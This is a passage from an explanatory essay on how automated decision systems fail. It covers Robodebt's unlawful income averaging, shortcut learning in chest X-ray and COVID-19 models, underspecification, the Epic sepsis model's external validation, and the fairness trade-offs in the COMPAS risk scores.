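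By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. This was a good opportunity to stop the scheme, but NACC found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had found that she failed to mention the 2014 advice at a meeting in January 2017. When the Ombudsman later received the advice, it came with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department, which had paused it in January, restarted it. It ran until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

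The NACC classed Withnell's and Wilson's conduct as serious corruption but referred neither to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading.

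The calculation was simple enough for a school pupil to check, so the software's complexity cannot be blamed for any of this. The people who could have stopped the scheme lacked a fact that others knew and did not pass on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

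The government settled a first class action in 2020 on terms that included more than A$720 million for debts it had unlawfully claimed and A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, the largest from a class action in Australian history (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. This brings the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion. The class action's funder has since gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). The government also plans to exempt the compensation from tax and from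 the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

### Evidence that can expose the gap

When a system predicts a proxy, its total error has two parts:

prediction − what matters = (prediction − proxy) + (proxy − what matters)

An accuracy score compares predictions with recorded values of the proxy, so it measures only the gap between those two. In Robodebt that gap was zero for the year as a whole, because 26 equal shares of a total always add up to the total. In the hospital it was small for both races. More data or a better training method can shrink it further, but neither changes the gap between the proxy and what it stands for. Scoring each group separately doesn't measure that second gap either. For the same reason, policing software that predicts arrests instead of crime, and hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings instead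 of good work, can pass every test of accuracy.

Measuring the second part requires information from outside the proxy. The most direct method is to take a sample of cases and measure what matters in each one. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests. In Australia, before sending any letters, officials could have picked a few hundred averaged debts at random and obtained the fortnightly pay records from employers. With 400 cases, the estimated share of false debts would have been within about five percentage points of the true figure, easily precise enough to decide whether to go ahead.

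Appeals are another source of evidence. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected the use of averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was still running, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People who appeal are not a random sample, so their cases cannot show how many debts were wrong. But a ruling that the method itself is unlawful applies to everyone whose debt depends on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing important first-level decisions of this kind and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

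If no good measure of the system's purpose exists, developers can still train models on several reasonable targets and check whether the models select the same people. At the hospital, Black patients made up between 14.1% and 26.7% of the top group, depending on the target. This comparison would have shown that the choice of target needed a justification, though not which target was right.

Any substitute measure can have its own faults. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how ill they are. The blood tests make the finding more convincing because they do not depend on a diagnosis, though patients still have to be tested. Illness is also a substitute measure, because the programme's places should go to the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients.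 To test that assumption, a hospital would have to offer some places at random and compare the outcomes of patients who got one with those of patients who did not.

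## Why do models pass their tests and then fail elsewhere?

A model can have the right target and score well on a sound test, yet still do badly at another hospital. A common reason is that it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the data the developers collected but not reliably elsewhere. The chest drains that models used to identify collapsed lungs were one example.

### How a shortcut gets past the test

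Suppose a set of X-rays contains two cues to pneumonia. A shadow in the lung gives the right answer in 85% of cases. A metal marker in the corner gives the right answer in 95%, because only one hospital uses it and most of that hospital's patients in the set have pneumonia.

Training lowers the average loss, so it favours the marker. The marker is also easier to learn than lung shadows, because it always has the same shape and position, while the shadows vary a lot. Once the model gets most examples right from the marker, learning to use the shadows can reduce the loss only a little more.

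The developers then test the model on X-rays they held back from the same set, where the marker still matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. A model that relies on the marker scores 95%, compared with 85% for one that relies on the lungs, so the developers keep the model that relies on the marker. At a hospital that puts the same marker on every X-ray, the marker can't distinguish one patient from another, and that model has almost no other information to use.

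Testing a model on held-back data can show that it has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut appears in every image from the same source.

### Models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that did this. The study used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others. The researchers trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new patients from both and on all the Indiana images.

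| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score for either hospital, which is possible because the AUC depends on how the model ranks pairs of patients. In the combined test, roughly 73% of the pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and a model can order such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

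A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of a typical image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The model did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone, so it probably hadn't become worse at reading lungs. The score of 0.931 was misleading from the start. But because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, the true score there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89.

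To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built artificial samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and always with 5% pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new patients from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had so few cases that the fall there could be chance, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be explained that way.

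Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

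Models performed significantly worse outside the hospitals where they were trained in three of the five comparisons. Those trained at one hospital scored significantly lower at the other, but their scores in Indiana were not significantly lower.

### The COVID-19 models

Researchers repeated the mistake on a large scale in 2020, when many teams rushed to build models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Several took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

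DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in a journal in 2021). Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and its 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. The model did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from its own sources and badly on the first set. The researchers had expected it to help that both Spanish collections came from one region and one research team.

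The size of the network did not explain the drop, because simpler models showed it too. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They checked this because the Spanish patients counted as positive had been identified by a laboratory test, and some might have had nothing visible on an X-ray.

The researchers also edited the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These letters looked different in the two collections. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by nearly 300 for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect in almost all of 1,000 trials. Moving one patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the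 positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results are for single images, but they show directly that the model responded to features with no medical meaning.

Tests at outside hospitals would not catch every shortcut of this kind. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If men are more likely to test positive at both the original and the new hospitals, a model that recognises men will seem to detect COVID-19 at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

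*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models of this kind, and names shortcuts as a major reason. Better data collection seems to help with some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test of four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The researchers found both differences in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test did not rule out other shortcuts in those three.

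A model's performance can also drop within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution (*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, 2024). The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. A shortcut may not have caused the drop, because the disease and the patients also changed over that period.

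### Many models with the same score

A test score can also be uninformative because many different models achieve it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the test don't determine which model the developer ends up with, and models with the same score may behave differently in use.

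They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

growth = β − 1/D

The growth rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 5 days. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well and would do equally well on a test using held-back counts from the same weeks, so more data from those weeks would not help to choose between them. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and about 15% in the second.

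Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, which leaves far more room for such ties. Training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on photographs that the researchers had pixelated or otherwise degraded.

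They found the same pattern in networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Copies that performed alike on familiar cameras differed more on a type of camera missing from the training data. A clinic with that camera would get a better or worse model depending on an arbitrary number, and the developer would not learn this from the usual test.

Underspecification and shortcuts are related but separate problems. In the pneumonia example, the wrong model scores higher on the test, whereas in the epidemic example good and bad models score equally well, so the developer may get a good one by luck. Adding a test on degraded photographs or photographs from an unfamiliar camera would help with both problems, provided the developers know which changes to test for.

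### Does the best model at home stay the best elsewhere?

There is a serious argument that shortcuts matter less than these cases suggest. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on data from a new source, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. All the models may do worse on the new data, but those that did better on the familiar data usually still do better than the others. If shortcuts were common, the argument goes, they would make some models more accurate on familiar data but less accurate on new data, and the points would no longer lie close to a line.

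In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the line itself came from averaging. An invented example with 1,000 outside images shows how that could happen.

| Model | Accuracy at home | On 750 of the outside images | On the other 250 | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% | 40% | 67.0% |
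| 2 | 85% | 75% | 60% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 80% | 75.5% |

The ranking over all 1,000 images is the same as on the original test data. It is reversed on three-quarters of the images, but large gains on the remaining quarter hide this in the overall result.

The researchers looked for such reversals in real data with a method they call OODSelect ("OOD" is short for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a new source). They trained 1,800 models on the same four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, varying the models' design, starting point and training settings. They ran every model on 71,433 images from a fifth collection and recorded which images each model got right.

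The search gives each outside image a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the image is in the chosen subset. A computer adjusts the weights step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

correlation(accuracy at home, accuracy on the subset) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The correlation runs from 1 (models that are more accurate on the original test data are always more accurate on the subset, along a straight line) to −1 (they are always less accurate on the subset, also along a straight line). The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size S, and λ sets how strictly. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers rescale the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%.

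The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77% of the total). The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for that subset size.

### Would any search find a reversal?

A computer searching for a negative correlation might find one in pure noise, because there are an astronomical number of ways to choose 55,000 images out of 71,433. Salaudeen and colleagues checked for this in several ways, most importantly by splitting the models. They used 60% for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the last 20% to calculate the published correlations. If the search had merely picked images that the better models happened to get wrong, there would have been no reason for other models to get the same images wrong, and the reversal would have disappeared.

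The researchers also compared their subsets with random ones and with the images that models misclassified most often.

| Images in the subset | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

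The random subsets kept the positive correlation, so taking a smaller sample does not cause a reversal. The hardest images, which might simply be blurred or wrongly labelled, are a more useful comparison because they test whether difficulty explains the reversal. This comparison is not very informative at 55,000 images, since the hardest 77% are bound to resemble the whole set. It is more informative at 30,000, where the correlation is 0.26 for the hardest images and −0.99 for the selected ones. At 10,000, the hardest images also show a moderate reversal, so difficulty may account for part of the effect in smaller subsets.

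Two further checks support the result for X-rays. In the subset, 39% of images were labelled "no finding", compared with 38% overall, so the search had not just collected images with one label. The reversal also held when the models used for the search and those used for the check came from different families of network design, though its strength changed.

The search worked better on some datasets than on others. In a set of 3,929 sketches of animals and objects, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 250, or 6%. For online comments labelled toxic or harmless, it contained about half. On tissue slides from one hospital, the correlation was −0.62 for a subset of 60,000. But it was +0.28 at the same size when calculated only from the models' rank order, which reduces the influence of a few extreme models. The negative correlation may therefore depend on a small number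 of unusual models. For the X-rays, both measures were negative for a subset of 55,000.

I would therefore reject the objection for the X-rays, and treat the tissue-slide result as doubtful.

 

### What a negative correlation means

Models that were more accurate on data from the four training collections tended to be less accurate on the subset. This is good evidence that they had learned something from those collections that reduced their accuracy on the subset, as a shortcut would. It does not show what the shortcut is or rule out a difference in labelling, because if the fifth hospital's labels followed other conventions, the models that had best learned the training collections' conventions would lose the most accuracy.

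A negative correlation also doesn't mean that the best model does badly on the subset. In the invented example, the correlation is close to −1, yet accuracy falls by only two percentage points and Model 3 is still right 74% of the time. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The word "could" matters because a correlation describes a tendency across hundreds of models, not the rank of any one of them. Salaudeen and colleagues are more careful in the published abstract, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" a product of lumping different images together.

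The affected patients are also hard to identify. One category of pleural condition (disease of the lining around the lungs) appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, and the mix of sex and race differed too, but these differences are too modest to make the subset a recognisable group of patients. The researchers held back models for testing but not images, so a hospital can't use the subset to tell whether its next patient belongs to it. A hospital that is choosing between models should instead compare them on its own patients, and separately for different kinds of patient, rather than trust a ranking from elsewhere.

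### A sepsis warning in use

Hospitals have relied on such figures when buying models. Epic Systems, a US company whose software holds many hospitals' medical records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis.

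Timing seems to explain much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often started to act, and the model's inputs include their orders. An order for antibiotics predicts sepsis very well in old records, but an alert that comes after the order gives the doctor no new information.

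Kamran and colleagues tested this more directly at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had apparently begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as a coin toss. Doctors everywhere order tests and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on those orders would also score well at a new hospital, and only a test limited to predictions made before treatment would reveal the problem.

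Epic disputed the 2021 findings, arguing that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a new version that relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. Local training should reduce the differences between hospitals, but predictions made before treatment still need to be scored, because each hospital's records also contain its doctors' orders.

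A low AUC also doesn't show whether the alerts help patients. In a randomised trial of the earlier version in an emergency department in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. The trial covered only one department, where a pharmacist also received the alerts, but it measured the time to antibiotics, which the hospital wanted to shorten.

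### Large models that answer questions about pictures

The models discussed so far each learned one task from one labelled collection. Large vision-language models, such as those behind commercial chatbots, learn from huge numbers of images and texts and answer questions about any picture. This varied training should make them rely less on a cue like one hospital's marker, and there is some evidence that it does. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on their subsets without further training, the models that did better on the four "home" collections generally did better on the subsets too, with a correlation of 0.94 for the X-rays. But the researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because these models were not trained specifically on the home collections and may have seen all the images before.

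Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in everyday pictures. They started with 11,225 questions that the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly in existing tests. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue, which left 124 questions. They then tested 15 models, five of which appear below.

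| Model | Original 124 questions | New images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little, because the researchers chose questions it had answered incorrectly. The other models' scores are more informative. If the questions were merely hard, those models would have scored about as well as guessing, but all 15 scored lower than that on the original questions, apparently because they tended to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o.

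The selection still exaggerates the problem. With only ten images of each kind and three chances to qualify, some questions probably met the 30-point rule by luck. The 124 questions were also selected from more than 55,000, so they show that such shortcuts exist and that different models share them, but not how often users encounter them.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading cues and then answer without relying on them, its score on the original questions rose from 16% to 42%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 25%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to current systems. Researchers can check a newer model by running it on the paired images, which show the same scene with and without the umbrella, and counting how often its answer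 changes.

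## Do unequal error rates always show that something is wrong?

A model's error rates nearly always differ between groups. Some of these differences are faults that a better model would remove, but others would remain however well the developers worked. The best-known dispute over how to tell them apart concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The score runs from 1 to 10 and draws on a questionnaire that defendants answer after their arrest.

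### What each side found

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, where COMPAS scores mainly inform decisions about whether to hold people in jail before trial. It treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

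| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people scoring 5–10 who had a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of the whole group who had a new arrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |

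Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score that could keep them in jail. The choice of threshold did not create this gap, which remained when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

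She also calculated how such a gap would affect penalties under a simple rule that gives everyone above the threshold the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who were not going to reoffend, the difference in average penalty is then the range of penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalty were either 12 months or nothing, Black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants.

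Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. A judge sees a defendant's score but doesn't know who will reoffend, so a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and 40% for the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. COMPAS did well by this test. Among defendants with scores of 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated for both groups. The table suggests that low scores slightly understated the risk for Black defendants, since 35% of those with scores of 1 to 4 had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with the same scores.

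### Why both findings can be true

Both sets of figures come from the same table, and Chouldechova derived an identity that explains how they are related. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the model flags pN × (1 − false negative rate) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

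false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The model flags 350 of them, along with 233 people who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 233 out of 500, or about 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The model flags 210 of them, along with 140 people who don't, so its false positive rate is 140 out of 700, or 20%. The false positive rates differ only because the groups have different base rates.

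A developer who wants the 20% rate in both groups has to let one of the other two quantities differ:

| | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with p = 0.3 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Group with p = 0.5, same PPV and false negative rate | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| Group with p = 0.5, same PPV and false positive rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Group with p = 0.5, same error rates | 78% | 30% | 20% |

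Some of these choices have serious drawbacks. In the third row, the model would miss 70% of the reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate. Chouldechova got a similar result for COMPAS. If PPV for Black defendants were held at the white level of 59%, lowering their false positive rate to the white rate would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups, and found that even small differences made many more combinations of error rates possible.

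In the Broward County counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The identity splits this ratio into three factors that multiply to 1.91. The odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its flags were also slightly more often right for Black defendants, which contributes 0.85. The difference in base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable as long as PPV was about equal, but it did not determine the exact size and kind of imbalance.

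The identity also helps show the effect of an error in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the journalists had included 998 reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a two-year follow-up, but had correctly left out people scored just as recently who had not reoffended. Removing the 998 lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. False positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and false negative rates barely change. With those rates fixed, the identity implies that overall PPV falls from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, but the score looks less reliable than either side's figures suggested.

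Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that people read as probabilities. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not. Call those two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

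p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

If p is 0.5, then 1 − x must equal y. If p is 0.3, then 0.3(1 − x) must equal 0.7y. With the same x and y in both groups, both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, at least one of the three conditions must fail. Kleinberg and his colleagues showed that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. A judge who estimates risks would face the same problem as an algorithm, because the proof does not depend on who or what produces the scores.

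Chouldechova's identity has nearly the same exceptions. The conflict disappears when the groups have equal base rates or when the model never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some reoffenders. Moving a single threshold usually doesn't help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the error rates of a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and finds a gap between the groups at every threshold. Setting a different threshold for each group can equalise error rates, but then two people with the same score get different treatment because of their group.

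These results might suggest that developers can do nothing except choose which kind of unfairness to accept. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show why that is too pessimistic. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, they prove that

weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group make-up

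Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and what happened. The last term is one group's share of the people who reoffend minus its share of the people who don't. Halving the mean squared error halves the total on the left, but an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to the other. In the paper's experiments, many published fairness methods mostly moved unfairness in this way. Opposite errors can cancel in this sum, so a low total doesn't guarantee that each part is small.

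### A model that is best for every group

Factors other than base rates can also produce a gap. Even models that make the best possible prediction for every group from the available information generally score differently across groups, however much data the developers collect (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

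In an invented example, a set of medical tests sorts patients into three kinds, with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having a disease. The best possible rule for predicting who has it is right for 90% of the first and last kinds and half of the middle kind. In group A, 20% of patients are in the middle, so the rule's accuracy is 82%. In group B, 60% are in the middle, so its accuracy is 66%. No other rule based on these tests would do better for B, and the 16-point gap exists only because more of B's patients are hard to classify.

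Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking for this with a controlled evaluation, which weights the whole population to match the group's mix of cases and then compares the model's scores on the two. Here, the model would also score 66% on a population with B's mix of patients, so the mix explains the gap. A remaining gap would have suggested that the same test results meant different risks in the two groups, and that a model could improve by taking group membership into account.

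They found signs of both situations in US census data. When the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps in performance. When the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and differences in the other inputs explained more of the gaps.

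A controlled evaluation can also fail to reveal a bad model. Suppose one of the tests could separate most of the middle patients into clear cases, but the model didn't use it. Accuracy would be needlessly low for B, yet the weighted comparison could still show no gap, because the model would be just as inaccurate for A's middle patients.

Selection causes a different problem, which no comparison within the records can reveal. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each group have a disease. A clinic has records for everyone in group A, but people in group B tend to go only when they feel ill. For every 1,000 people in group B, the clinic has records for all 200 who are sick but only 400 of the 800 who are healthy, so a third of the people in its group B records have the disease. A model trained on these records estimates group B's risk at 33%, and it looks well calibrated when tested on held-back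 records from the same clinic. A model that gave the true figure of 20% would seem to underestimate the risk. If the clinic had instead missed half of group B at random, the model would have learned the correct 20%.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to state their assumptions about how the data were produced, use them to decide what to control for, and report the controlled results alongside the ordinary score for each group. Their analysis applies when accurate prediction for every group serves the system's purpose, which isn't the case for the hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness.

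### When the base rates are in doubt

The base rates of 51% and 39% used to defend COMPAS come from arrest records. Police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime, and if they arrest offenders from one group more often, the difference in base rates is partly due to policing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes on these grounds that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

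The direction of the bias probably depends on the crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are arrested for drug offences at more than twice the rate. For robbery and assault, however, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that arrest rates were generally higher when the offender was white, based on incidents known to police in 16 states. The COMPAS score in this dispute covers new offences of any kind, so it is hard to know how far its recorded base rates are off, or for which group.

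Error rates can differ between groups even if the groups' true reoffending rates are equal. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) tested this by assuming that white defendants in Broward County had reoffended as often as Black defendants, and that the records had missed the difference. For simplicity, it also assumed that the records were correct for Black defendants and that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit. The records do not show which white defendants the missing reoffenders would be, so the paper calculated the results for every possibility. Under most of them, the gaps in error rates were larger than the recorded ones. The white false positive rate would be highest if every missing reoffender had a low score, but even then the paper's formula gives a rate of only about 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants.

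This considerably weakens Northpointe's defence. If the true base rates were equal, the difference in error rates would be a fault in the score rather than a mathematical result of different base rates. The score would have passed its calibration test only because the test used the same flawed records.

Base rates can be correct and still result from unfair treatment. If bad housing gives one group more asthma, a model that predicts asthma accurately will give that group higher scores. Lowering those scores to match another group's would make the model worse at finding people who need treatment, and would not improve the housing.

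### Telling the gaps apart

A gap is repairable if another model, trained on information the developer has or could get, does better for the disadvantaged group without doing worse in some other way that matters. For example, the replacement for the police face-matching software made no errors on the same photographs at the right threshold. This is the perfect-prediction exception, so the old software's unequal errors were not mathematically unavoidable. Poor calibration for one group is also a sign of a fault, provided that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. Where the law allows, developers may be able to correct it by adding more data from that group or using group membership as an input.

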